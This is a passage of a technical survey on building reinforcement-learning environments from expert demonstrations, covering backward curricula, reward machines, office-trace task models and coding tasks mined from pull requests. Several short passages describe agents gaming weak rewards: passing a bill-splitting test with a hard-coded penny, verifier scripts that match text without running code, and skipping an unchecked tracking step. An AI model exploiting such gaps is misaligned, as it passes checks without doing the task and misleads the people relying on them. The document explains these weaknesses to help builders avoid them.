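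This is the ideal case, in which the agent learns a decision from one success and never forgets it. Salimans and Chen checked the argument on a toy problem, a walk along a cliff where one of two actions at each step leads over the edge and only the far end earns a reward. Training time grew exponentially with the length of the cliff when the agent always started at the beginning, but only with the square of the length when the start moved backwards from the far end.

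### Moving the start backwards

Salimans and Chen recorded a single game. Both were novices, so they used a tool that let them rewind after a mistake, and they scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. Expert players score more than ten times as much without such help. The game ran in an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console, and the recording included the emulator's full state at each moment. The researchers could therefore restart the game from any point in it. Training went as follows:

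1. Place the reset point at the end of the recording.
2. Start 1,024 copies of the game, each from a saved state in a short stretch that ends at the reset point.
3. Replay the few recorded actions that led to that state, so that the agent's network has the recent screens in memory, but leave them out of the training data.
4. Let the agent play on, and use proximal policy optimisation to increase its game score.
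5. Count an attempt as a success if it earns at least as many points as the demonstrator earned from the same moment onwards.
6. When at least 20% of attempts succeed, move the reset point back slightly. Stop when it reaches the beginning of the game.

A threshold of 20% can be enough because the agent keeps practising the later stretches, which every attempt from an earlier point has to pass through.

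The recording supplies the starting states and a score to match. The reward comes from the game itself, with none for resembling the demonstration, so the agent was free to improve on it. The agent reached 74,500 points in about 12 minutes by picking up more diamonds. At one point it also took a different route, using a key that neither researcher had known would reappear after a while.

The two best earlier results that Salimans and Chen list also used human play, but rewarded or trained the agent for following it. A method that learned from YouTube videos scored 41,098 points, and one that combined imitation with RL scored 29,384. Two methods that explored without demonstrations scored 3,705.5 and 6,600. The comparison is rough because the field had no standard amount of randomness for testing agents on this game. An earlier team had started Atari games from demonstration states, but did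 not move the starting point from the end of the demonstration to the beginning. Salimans and Chen found it vital to move the starting point in this order, and a schedule fixed in advance did not work well enough on hard games.

### Where the method failed

The training run used 128 GPUs for two weeks and about 50 billion frames of play, so the researchers could not repeat it often enough to measure its reliability. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), a blog post on the same work, reported that results varied substantially between runs and that some runs never converged.

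The trained agent was also fragile. In the original game, the same button presses always have the same effect. When the researchers made the game repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the agent's average score fell to about 10,000. Random actions 1% of the time lowered it to 8,400. Such disturbances hurt human players too, but less. Starting with up to 30 idle actions did little harm, so the agent had not simply memorised a sequence of button presses. However, it had learned to play well only close to its usual route.

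On two other Atari games, *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*, the researchers found no settings that worked for the whole backward sequence. One difficulty is that an agent starting from an early state almost never reaches the exact states later in the recording, because its actions are partly random and it plays at a different rhythm from the demonstrators. It has to recognise that a slightly different situation calls for the same response, which may be harder in games with small or confusing images. The amount of randomness also needs careful adjustment. The agent makes too many mistakes to finish a long game if there is too much, and stops trying alternatives if there is too little.

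Salimans and Chen's method also needs an environment that can return to any recorded moment, while the imitation methods it beat only need to start the game from the beginning. A video of someone playing would not be enough, because the screen does not determine the emulator's full state. For the same reason, the refund clerk's recording alone would not let an agent start halfway through the form. A real helicopter cannot be reset to an upside-down position in mid-air.

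### Starting states from motion capture

In a physics simulator, an attempt can start upside down. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, taught simulated figures to run, kick and turn backflips from motion-capture clips that lasted between half a second and five seconds. Each frame shows the body's pose but not the forces at the joints, so the agent has to discover those by practice. Every attempt starts from a random frame of the clip. The clip also supplies a reward for tracking it:

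r = 0.65 × pose + 0.10 × joint velocity + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.10 × centre of mass

Each term equals 1 for a perfect match and shrinks as the squared error grows. For example, the pose term is exp(−2 × the sum of squared joint-angle errors), so a sum of 0.5 reduces it to about 0.37. The researchers set the weights themselves, as the Stanford team had done for the helicopter's penalties.

A backflip is hard to learn from the beginning because jumping increases the reward only if the figure can land. If it falls, it gets less reward than it would by staying on the ground, so it learns not to jump. Starting in mid-air lets it learn the landing before it masters the take-off. Peng and colleagues did not need to move the starting point backwards step by step, probably because the clips are short and every frame gives a reward.

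Peng and colleagues tested the value of these starts by training the same skills from a fixed starting pose. The backflip's average reward, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, fell from 0.791 to 0.730, and the sideflip's fell from 0.823 to 0.717. The spin kick and the walk hardly changed. Without the mid-clip starts, the figure never turned over in the backflip and only made a small backward hop. Its score fell only slightly because the tracking reward gave this hop 92% of the reward for a real backflip. Most of the scores come from a single training run, although the researchers observed the same behaviours in others.

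Rewarding an agent for tracking a recording is also a poor substitute for rewarding it for achieving the task's goal. A figure trained only to imitate a baseball pitch hit a target in 5% of trials, compared with 75% when it was also rewarded for hitting the target. With the target reward alone, it succeeded in 93% of trials, but by running to the target with the ball. The recording showed that the ball should be thrown, which the target reward did not specify.

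### Starting a language model partway through a solution

When a language model solves a maths problem, the state is the text so far. A developer can return to the middle of an expert's solution by pasting its opening lines into the prompt. This takes little compute, restores the state exactly and requires no emulator.

In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the backward method to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023. They cut each correct solution at five or six points, gave the model the text before each cut and rewarded it for reaching the right final answer. On maths problems, a wrong answer also earned a small reward if it was a number.

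Moving the cut backwards in stages raised average accuracy on eight sets of reasoning tasks only slightly, to 62.8%, compared with 61.5% for RL that always started from the question. Accuracy dropped sharply whenever a new stage began, possibly because the model had adapted to problems that were nearly finished. Xi and colleagues then mixed all the cuts throughout training, a version they call R3, and the average rose to 65.6%. Giving a larger reward for success from earlier cuts, which are harder, lowered accuracy on all three tasks where they tried it.

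Problems differ in how much help they need. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) adjusted the opening for each problem, showing less of the solution after the model's attempts mostly succeeded and more after they mostly failed. They tested this method on an artificial task with 16 linked steps, where a random answer is right once in 65,536 tries. A small model learned the task in under 700 training iterations. R3 reached a reward of only 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 iterations, and RL without openings taught the model little beyond the format of an answer. But Amani and colleagues found no benefit for instruction-tuned models or for models already trained on most of the problem types.

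Results from Carnegie Mellon University suggest that this limit depends on the problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, used an instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, but chose maths problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took a solution, usually written by a person, and gave the model openings of several lengths from it. They kept the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used an opening of random length, less than a quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts included the opening, and the other half contained only the problem. In the results below, the model attempted every problem without an opening.

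| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, at least one success in 16 | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| RL from the problem alone | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| RL with and without openings (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Copying the full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

The model trained on the hard problems, so HMMT, a mathematics competition, is the better test of general skill. Training with openings scored nearly seven percentage points higher there than ordinary RL. The openings mattered even more when the researchers added about a thousand easy problems to the training set. Ordinary RL then concentrated on problems the model could already solve and reached only 2.2% on the hard ones, while training with openings reached 14.0%. The last row shows that training the model to copy the same expert solutions made it worse. Qu and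 colleagues attribute this to the difference between how people write up solutions and how the model reasons.

POPE never moves the start back to the beginning. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model still improves on problems without an opening because it often goes back over the opening while it reasons, and so also practises in situations it could reach alone. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the opening. It then solved more problems when given the opening and fewer without it, which fits their explanation.

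*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) argues that this explanation is incomplete. In experiments on two hard problems, the researchers trained a model only on attempts that began with part of an earlier solution, and it also improved on attempts that began without one. They attribute this to the neural network generalizing what it learns to related inputs. Like the Atari agent with its reappearing key, the model could also depart from the solution it started with. The earlier solution to one problem relied on the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model mentioned the theorem less and less as training went on.

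The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related method called BREAD, which starts a small model's attempts from a short piece of the beginning of an expert solution. It is for small models that can neither imitate a full expert solution nor find a correct one on their own.

When an agent acts in an environment, the state of the environment has to match the text of the opening. If the opening says the agent has picked up a key, the agent in the simulated room has to be holding that key. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) therefore replays a stronger teacher model's recorded actions in the environment before the student takes over. In a crafting game called TextCraft, replay alone was not enough, but the student improved on harder tasks when the researchers also trained it on the replayed actions. POPE, by contrast, never trains the model on the opening.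 Most of the results come from single runs, and the method requires recordings that can be replayed and checked.

Starting only from recorded states also leaves the agent unprepared for its own mistakes, as behaviour cloning does. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) addresses this for language-model agents by adding a second stage. The agent first practises from progressively earlier points in successful recordings. It then starts from the normal beginning and practises over increasingly long stretches, which take it into situations outside the recordings. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) had already combined a backward stage with a forward one, and needed fewer demonstrations than the backward stage alone.

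### Whether an expert is needed

An agent can also collect useful starting states by itself. In 2019, Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber published Go-Explore, which saves the game states it discovers, returns to promising ones and explores from there. After it found high-scoring routes through *Montezuma's Revenge*, they used those routes instead of a human demonstration to train an agent with Salimans and Chen's backward method. The agent averaged more than 43,000 points. This approach still needs a game that can be restored to saved states and a score that shows which routes are good.

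*STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes the score from the exploration stage too, and uses the discovered states as targets instead of starting points. The researchers tested this in two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). A program takes random valid actions and stores the simulation's responses, such as "You heat the potato 1 using the microwave 1." The researchers discard error messages and replay each sequence of actions three times to check that it always leads to the same message. The agent then starts from the same initial situation, sees the target message and earns a reward of 1 if it makes that message appear.

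They trained two sizes of Qwen3 on these targets with GRPO, and then on ordinary tasks with written instructions. The table gives average success rates on the ordinary tasks.

| Training | ALFWorld, 4B model | ScienceWorld, 4B model | ALFWorld, 8B model | ScienceWorld, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 23.6% | 75.2% | 31.5% |
| Discovered targets only | 44.9% | 21.0% | 77.2% | 33.1% |
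| Ordinary tasks only | 86.1% | 49.6% | 92.4% | 52.1% |
| Discovered targets, then ordinary tasks | 92.0% | 55.5% | 97.5% | 56.0% |

Practice on discovered targets made later training more effective in all four cases, by about four to six percentage points. Without the later training, practice helped much less, and the smaller model got slightly worse at ScienceWorld. Targets found by random exploration also worked better than those found by a stronger language model, leading to 55.5% on ScienceWorld compared with 52.6%. Lei and colleagues suggest that the stronger model kept to actions that resemble human tasks and so saw less of the environment.

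Demonstrations still helped in these experiments. For the smaller model on ScienceWorld, the researchers also collected 200 successful recordings from a stronger language model, rather than a human expert, and trained the agent to copy them. Copying followed by ordinary tasks reached 58.4%, higher than discovered targets followed by ordinary tasks. Copying, then discovered targets, then ordinary tasks reached 65.9%, so the recordings and the discovered targets seem to teach different things.

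The comparison in the table also gives one side more training, since the discovered targets add up to 80 training steps. Another test makes it less likely that the extra steps explain the whole difference. The researchers trained one model on discovered targets in ScienceWorld and another for the same number of steps on ordinary ScienceWorld tasks, then trained both on ALFWorld. The first reached 89.4% and the second 86.9%. On a benchmark of phone apps, where they used only discovered targets, success rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, or about four more tasks out of 117, which is too few to establish much.

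State2State depends on conditions that text simulations meet unusually well. The environment must return to the same starting situation, the same actions must lead to the same result, and the observation must be a good guide to the state. Even in a text simulation, an observation can leave out part of the state. For example, the message about the potato would be the same whether the agent had left the fridge open or closed. A random explorer can discover that the potato can be heated, but it cannot learn whether anyone wants it hot. In these experiments, that information came from the ordinary tasks, which had written instructions and verifiers and account for most of the improvement in the table.

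## Warehouse rounds and office work: recovering the steps of a task

Recordings of experts show the order of their steps, but not which parts of that order matter. Researchers have tried to recover the steps of a task from the rounds of a simulated warehouse robot and from the screens of office workers.

### Why the reward needs a memory

The robot moves on a four-by-four grid. It has to visit the pickup point in the bottom right corner, then the drop-off point in the top left corner, and then start again, without entering a danger zone of four cells. Its state is just the cell it occupies.

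Suppose the reward depends only on that cell, with 1 for the pickup point and 1 for the drop-off point. The robot then earns the most by staying as close as it can to one of them. Changing these amounts doesn't fix the problem. From a cell in the middle, the robot should head for the drop-off point if it has just been to the pickup point, and for the pickup point otherwise. But a reward that depends only on the cell is the same in both cases, so the same action is best in both.

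An engineer could add "carrying a package" to the state, and Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general way of doing this. A reward machine is a small diagram of nodes and arrows, with one node active at a time. A labelling function L gives each cell a label, such as "pickup". When the robot enters cell s′ while node u is active, the label determines the next node and the reward:

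next node = δ_u(u, L(s′))

reward = δ_r(u, L(s′))

A machine for the warehouse could have three nodes. The rewards below are only for illustration.

| Active node | Label of the cell the robot enters | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch (the starting node) | Pickup | Deliver | 0 |
| Fetch | Drop-off or ordinary floor | Fetch | 0 |
| Deliver | Drop-off | Fetch | 1 |
| Deliver | Pickup or ordinary floor | Deliver | 0 |
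| Fetch or Deliver | Danger | Failed | −1 |
| Failed | Any | Failed | 0 |

Visiting the drop-off point without a package now earns nothing. If the agent observes the active node as well as the cell, there are 16 × 3 = 48 combined situations. The reward then depends only on the current situation and the robot's next move, so ordinary RL works again. In *Reward Machines* (2020), the same researchers also showed the agent the machine, so it could learn more from each move. For example, when the robot steps into the drop-off cell during Fetch, the agent learns both what that step earns in Fetch and what it would have earned in Deliver.

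### Inferring the machine from an expert's routes

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) inferred the nodes and cell labels from behaviour instead of having a person supply them. Their algorithm is given the grid, how the robot's moves work and the maximum number of nodes. It is also given the expert's policy, which is the probability of each move given the current cell and the sequence of cells before it. It does not observe rewards, labels or nodes. The expert is a computed policy, not a person, and is optimal for the hidden machine apart from some deliberate randomness.

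The inference uses one rule. If the expert behaves differently in the same cell after two different histories, those histories must have ended in different nodes, because nothing else could explain the difference. Suppose the expert usually moves up or left from a middle cell after passing through the pickup point, but down or right after passing through the drop-off point. This difference rules out every machine with a single node. If the two histories are equally long, it also rules out every machine that gives all cells the same label, since such a machine would end in the same node both times.

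The researchers describe each candidate machine with yes-or-no variables, such as "cell 7 has label 2" and "label 2 leads from node 1 to node 3". Each pair of histories with different behaviour adds a constraint. A satisfiability solver then searches for the candidates whose values meet every constraint.

Shehab and colleagues proved that histories longer than the number of cells times the square of the maximum number of nodes add no further constraints. For a warehouse machine with at most three nodes, this limit is 16 × 3² = 144. Any longer history contains a loop, and removing the loop doesn't change the node where the history ends under either the true machine or the candidate.

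In practice, histories of up to nine cells were enough. They left 12 solutions, which all described the same task and differed only in how the nodes and labels were numbered. The data contain no names for nodes or labels, so swapping "node 2" and "node 3" throughout a solution produces another valid one. The algorithm fixes the number of the starting node and the label of the first cell. The machine in the table has three nodes and four labels, which leaves two ways to number the other nodes and six ways to number the other labels, or 12 combinations.

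The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so using all of them soon becomes impractical. In a second task, patrolling four rooms in order, histories of up to nine cells gave 414 million pairs with different behaviour, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. The researchers therefore developed a way to start with short histories and choose which longer ones to ask about.

With histories of up to three cells, more than 150,000 candidate machines still fitted the warehouse expert's behaviour. The researchers kept 10,000 of them and compared a sample of 100. Their algorithm generates pairs of longer histories that end in the same cell, then counts how many of the sampled machines put both histories in the same node and how many don't. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the algorithm eliminates the machines that put them in the same node, which could be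 50 of the sample or only five. If the expert behaves the same, it eliminates none, since an expert can act alike in two different nodes. The algorithm ranks each pair by the smaller of the two counts and checks the expert's behaviour for the top 250. It then adds the new constraints and repeats the process with histories one cell longer.

All 15 trials with this sample size reached the 12 equivalent solutions by a history length of 12. Asking about random pairs produced no useful constraints even at length 20. On the patrol task, the chosen queries cut the memory needed for the pairs to about 0.15 gigabytes and halved the computing time.

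The method requires the expert's action probabilities after any history. Recordings of human warehouse workers would contain only the routes they took. If workers turned left six times in ten after one history and four times in ten after another, the difference could be chance. Shehab and colleagues suggest using statistical estimates in such cases, and they describe their work as a foundation rather than a complete practical method. The method also recovers only the nodes, arrows and labels. Recovering the rewards on the arrows requires a separate round of IRL, where many rewards again fit the same behaviour.

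### Reward programs with blanks

*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2022) had earlier reversed this division of work. An engineer writes down the steps that matter, and demonstrations determine how much reward each one earns. In the paper's simplest test, Door-Key, an agent on an eight-by-eight grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The engineer writes a reward program that responds to events such as picking up the key, but leaves the five reward amounts blank.

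Badly chosen amounts can make such a program fail. If the agent gains 0.5 for picking up the key and loses 0.2 for dropping it, it gains 0.3 each time it does both, and it may never go to the door. If the penalty for closing the door is too large, an agent early in its training may learn to avoid the door altogether. The engineer can therefore add constraints, such as requiring that the two amounts for the key add up to no more than zero and that no event earn more than reaching the goal.

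To fill in the blanks, the algorithm proposes amounts and trains an agent on the resulting reward. It also trains a neural network to distinguish the agent's attempts from the demonstrations, then adjusts the amounts to make the two harder for the network to distinguish. In Door-Key and a harder task with several rooms, one demonstration worked as well as ten. In the hardest task, a maze with locked rooms and hidden keys, performance held up with six demonstrations but fell sharply with fewer.

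The finished programs also worked in larger environments. A program completed with demonstrations from a two-room maze helped an agent learn mazes of up to nine rooms faster than existing methods that used the game's own reward. This is probably because the program refers to events, such as unlocking a door, that mean the same thing in a maze of any size. But the engineer had to supply those events, and Zhou and Li named reducing that effort as their next goal. *GRACE* (2025) goes further by having language models write and revise the whole reward program, in Python, from expert demonstrations.

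### Separating the tasks in an office recording

A recording from a grid world is already a list of cells from a single task, but office workers produce more than a thousand clicks and keystrokes an hour and switch between tasks. The refund clerk might stop halfway through a refund form to answer a message about next week's shifts. A builder who treated the recording as one task would make answering that message a step in every refund.

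Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, developed a method called Task Model Induction to separate the tasks and describe the structure of each. It uses GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, at every stage:

1. The model compares the screenshots before and after each click or keystroke and describes what changed.
2. It groups these events into actions, and the actions into activities with one immediate aim, such as finding the delivery date.
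3. It assigns each activity to an existing task or starts a new one. For each task it keeps a summary and a list of identifiers, such as "order 1182", which connect activities in different applications. At the end it merges tasks with the same goal.
4. For each task, it builds one tree of goals and subgoals and another of the order and repetition of the steps, and then reconciles them.

The second tree can contain sequences, steps repeated for each item in a collection, and steps repeated until some condition holds. For example, a worker may set up several accounts one after another, or keep correcting a web page until it passes a check. The tree has no "if", because a recording shows only the branch the worker took. The refund clerk's tree could include "check the tracking page, then issue the refund", but not "refuse if the parcel arrived on time".

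To test how well the method separates tasks, the researchers took 38 recorded work sessions, each devoted to one of 15 tasks. They cut each session into two to four pieces and made 126 artificial recordings, each by shuffling together pieces from two to 15 different tasks. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which compares the method's grouping with the true one by looking at whether each pair of activities belongs to the same task. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is the score expected by chance. The method scored 0.974 on average, and its count of tasks was off by about 0.5.

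This result is impressive because almost all of the mixed tasks shared at least one application. However, Jiang and colleagues did not try any other method on this test, and every piece contained at least ten activities. Real interruptions can be much shorter, like the clerk's reply about next week's shifts.

To evaluate the task structure, the researchers used the original 38 sessions and had two other language models judge the results. The table gives the percentage of each method's steps that the judge considered an accurate description of what happened.

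| Method | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-by-phase summary of the recording | 30.3% | 68.6% |
| Task model from a single prompt | 23.4% | 47.8% |
| Task Model Induction | 74.9% | 87.8% |

Jiang and colleagues present the 74.9% as the share of recorded steps that their method reconstructs, but their scoring guide measures the accuracy of the steps in the output, so a method could score well while leaving steps out. Both judges rank the three methods in the same order, but their method's lead over the summary is about 45 percentage points with the first judge and 19 with the second. The method did worse where workers were correcting errors, which happened in 89% of sessions, and the first judge accepted 66.7% of the steps in those cases.

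The last test was whether the task models help an agent. For each of 20 families of tasks, the researchers made a task model from one successful demonstration. A program then turned the task model into a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent reads before starting work. GPT-5 mini attempted other tasks from the same families and succeeded on 18.57% of them with these skills, 14.29% with skills from the best alternative source, 10.00% with skills written by experts and 8.57% with no skill.

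The reported gain of 30.0% is relative. The absolute gain is about four percentage points, from 14.29% to 18.57%. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 70 tasks, which would make the gain three tasks. The experts' skills helped surprisingly little, given that they covered the required content best.

Task Model Induction therefore produces skills for agents, but not yet training environments. A task model lists goals and steps, so a builder would still have to rebuild the software, supply starting data and write a verifier before an agent could practise the task. The task model could suggest what the verifier should check, provided that its steps are ones the task requires.

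### Habits, requirements and rules nobody broke

An expert's habits can look like requirements. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (Torrey, 2020) gives an example in which practice revealed the difference. In a simulated game, a courier has to take four packages to a platform while avoiding 20 moving vehicles. Torrey recorded one demonstration, in which she collected all four packages and delivered them together. The agent used it to form hypotheses about cause and effect, including that arriving at the platform with four packages leads to success.

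The demonstration did not show that the courier could also deliver fewer packages at a time. The agents tended to discover this while practising, and some developed different strategies as a result. They also had to discover that hitting a vehicle ends the game, because a successful demonstration contains no collisions. They learned both facts from the game's responses to their actions and its signals of success or failure.

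Practice in a replica of the shop's office software would reveal only the steps that the software enforces. If an agent skips the courier's tracking page, the refund form still works, so the check would seem unnecessary, but the shop may still require it. A verifier has to enforce the steps that the software doesn't. If it checks only the final payment, the agent can learn to issue refunds without checking the tracking page.

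The warehouse method cannot separate habit from task, because it counts every dependence on history as evidence of another node. Suppose a worker walks clockwise after one delivery and anticlockwise after the next, for variety. The inferred machine would need extra nodes to track the direction, and they would look like stages of the job.

A rule that nobody breaks in the recordings causes the opposite problem. Shehab and colleagues' algorithm identified the danger zone correctly, but it had access to the expert's behaviour after any history, including those that pass through the zone. Such histories can occur because the simulated robot sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. If human workers never entered the zone, the recordings would not show how they behave after entering it, and the algorithm could not distinguish those cells from ordinary floor. The workers' detours might hint at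 a rule or just be habit. Many office rules leave no such clue. If no customer in the recordings asks for a second refund on the same order, the recordings cannot show that the shop forbids one.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow-to-Skill*, try to keep such gaps visible. Their method also turns recordings into skills, but it labels each statement as directly recorded, inferred from repeated behaviour or unsupported by the recordings. When the recordings don't cover a case, the skill should flag the gap or include a request for clarification instead of an invented rule. The method is also meant to keep rare approval and checking steps that a summary might drop. The label for repeated behaviour is useful to a builder because it would include habits, although it doesn't show which of those behaviours are habits.

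Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 70 existing skills by comparing how agents behaved with the original and the reconstructed versions. The method scored 0.503 for consistency, slightly ahead of the 0.455 scored by a skill-writing tool from the AI company Anthropic, but it did worse than that tool on one of the eight types of skill. The test was also easier than an office would be, because the researchers listed the paths through each skill that had several steps and collected ten recordings of every path, including the rare ones. A month of recordings of ordinary refund work might not include a clerk handling a suspected fraud.

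## Pull requests: turning programmers' past fixes into coding environments

To make an environment from recordings of office work, a builder has to rebuild the software, invent its data and write a verifier. Programmers' records often supply all three. Software projects keep every past version of their code, and programmers who fix a bug often add tests to check the fix. Since 2023, researchers have turned hundreds of thousands of such fixes into environments for coding agents. The tests have been the weak point, because programmers wrote them to check one particular fix.

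### How one fix becomes an environment

A software project keeps its code and change history in a repository. On GitHub, a website that hosts many public repositories, users report a fault by opening an issue, a written description of the problem. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they accept it. A merged pull request therefore includes evidence that another expert approved the result, which the refund clerk's recording lacked.

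*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used merged pull requests to test language models. As an invented example, suppose a small program divides restaurant bills. Its function `split_bill(total, people)` works in pence and returns a list of what each person owes. A user opens an issue saying that a £10 bill split three ways loses a penny, because `split_bill(1000, 3)` returns [333, 333, 333]. A programmer changes the function so that the people at the start of the list pay any leftover pennies, and adds a test that expects [334, 333, 333].

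The builder separates the pull request into the fix and the new test, and then takes these steps:

1. Restore the code as it was just before the pull request.
2. Add the new test and run all the relevant tests.
3. Apply the programmer's fix and run them again.
4. Keep the task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passes after it.
5. Remove the fix, hide the tests and give the agent the old code and the text of the issue.

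| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| £10 between three people gives [334, 333, 333] | Fails | Passes |
| £9 between three people gives [300, 300, 300] | Passes | Passes |
| £5 for one person gives [500] | Passes | Passes |

The agent earns a reward of 1 if all three tests pass on its version of the code, and 0 otherwise. The last two tests matter because an agent could pass the first by always adding a penny to the first share, which would split the £9 bill into [301, 300, 300]. The median SWE-bench task has 51 tests of existing behaviour, in addition to the tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it.

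This environment avoids several of the replica shop's problems. The repository stores the exact starting state. The agent runs the real program, so nobody has to decide how a replica would respond to an unexpected input. To reset the environment, the builder starts a fresh copy of a container, which packages the code with the other software it needs.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) noted in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that a pull request contains the solution but not the steps the programmer took to reach it. The agent cannot copy the programmer's searches, guesses and failed attempts, so it has to work out for itself how to turn the old code into a working fix.

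### From a benchmark to training sets

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the tests. They then ran the tests and discarded code that would not install, which left 2,294 tasks. The best model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. They also published 19,000 pull requests for training, but without environments to run the code in.

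Getting old code to run takes the most work. A program from 2019 may need specific versions of dozens of other packages, and its installation instructions may be out of date or missing. For SWE-Gym, the first public training set of this kind, Pan and colleagues extracted 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories but built environments for only 11 of the repositories. They configured the packages by hand, which took about 200 hours of their time and 10,000 hours of processor time. This produced 2,438 working tasks, at about five minutes of human work each.

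The researchers used the tests to filter training examples rather than for RL. Two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted the tasks, and the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy 491 attempts that passed the tests. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked, rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Training the model on its own successful attempts did not help in the same set-up.

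*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the installation. A language model finds the files likely to contain installation instructions and writes a recipe from them. If the installation or the tests fail, the model uses the error messages to revise the recipe. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. About 450,000 pull requests yielded 153,400 candidates, of which roughly one in seven became one of the final 21,336 tasks.

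In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) instead got the current version of each repository running first and then created many faults in it, so all the tasks from a repository share one environment. One way to create a fault was to show a language model an old pull request and ask it to undo the change in the current code. The researchers kept a fault if at least one existing test that used to pass now failed. The code without the fault serves as the solution.

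Undoing pull requests cost 5.53 cents per attempt, and 33.8% of attempts produced a usable fault, so the cost was about 16 cents per usable fault. Other methods were cheaper, and the whole set of 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The $1,360 includes written issues for only 10,000 of the faults, at 2.54 cents per issue. A Qwen model trained to copy 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a gain of 33.4 percentage points.

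Yang and colleagues also tested whether faults from real pull requests are better for training than artificial ones. They trained a smaller model on 507 successful attempts at each kind of task. The model solved 9.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on undone pull requests, 8.8% after training on functions that a language model had rewritten from their descriptions, and 8.6% after training on mechanical changes such as deleting a condition. These differences are well within the margins of error. The model did clearly worse, at 5.7%, only after training on faults that a language model had introduced on request.

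The written issue may not need to come from a person either. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write issues from code changes and the tests that failed before those changes. Training on tasks with these issues gave a success rate of 27.8%, compared with 28.0% for tasks with real ones. In these experiments, much of the value of programmers' work therefore seems to come from the working code and its tests, and less from the record of how a particular fault arose.

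### A pipeline for 33 million pull requests

The largest of these collections comes from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) began with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them to about a million. The team then trained a model to build an environment from each pull request by installing the software and writing a short script that serves as the verifier. The model can check its work with one command that applies the programmer's fix and another that removes it.

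A script has to fail on the old code and succeed on the fixed code. If it doesn't, the agent gets the result and tries again, for up to 100 turns. On pull requests set aside for testing, these retries raised the success rate from 82.6% to 94%.

However, a script can satisfy this rule without running the program. In the bill-splitting example, it could search the file for `if i < extra`, which appears only in the fixed version, and so fail before the fix and succeed after it. It would also reject every correct solution with different wording and accept a broken one that contained that text. Chen and colleagues therefore had a language model inspect each script and reject those that only search the text. Of the scripts that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a comparison of building agents, 85.0% distinguished the old code from the new, but only 77.8% did so by running it.

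The pipeline succeeded on 75.9% of the filtered pull requests. These and a further batch without linked issues produced 807,693 environments from almost 53,000 repositories in many programming languages.

| Collection | Researchers | Starting material | How the code was made to run | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Jimenez and colleagues | 90,000 pull requests | By hand | 2,294 |
| SWE-Gym | Pan and colleagues | 64,689 candidate tasks | Mostly by hand, in 11 repositories | 2,438 |
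| SWE-rebench | Badertdinov and colleagues | 450,000 pull requests | Recipes from a language model | 21,336 |
| SWE-smith | Yang and colleagues | 128 repositories | An agent, with a person checking | 50,137 |
| SWE-Universe | Chen and colleagues | 33.3 million pull requests | An agent | 807,693 |

Chen and colleagues removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model, then used the remaining environments for RL, with the script's pass or fail result as the reward. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from about 32% to a peak of 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python. This is direct evidence that past fixes can supply a usable reward, although reporting the peak of a training curve slightly overstates the gain.

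Even without manual work, building environments takes noticeable time, storage and money. In an experiment with 900 tasks, *Change2Task* (2026) reports 3.60 hours of set-up time and 6.20 gigabytes of storage per task when each task had its own environment. Sharing environments reduced this to 1.50 hours and 1.79 gigabytes. The net saving was only $0.23 per task, or 10.8%, which implies that each task cost about $2. Creating new faults modelled on old fixes can also take little computing. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports an average of about 17,450 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per fault.

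### Rewarding resemblance to the programmer's fix

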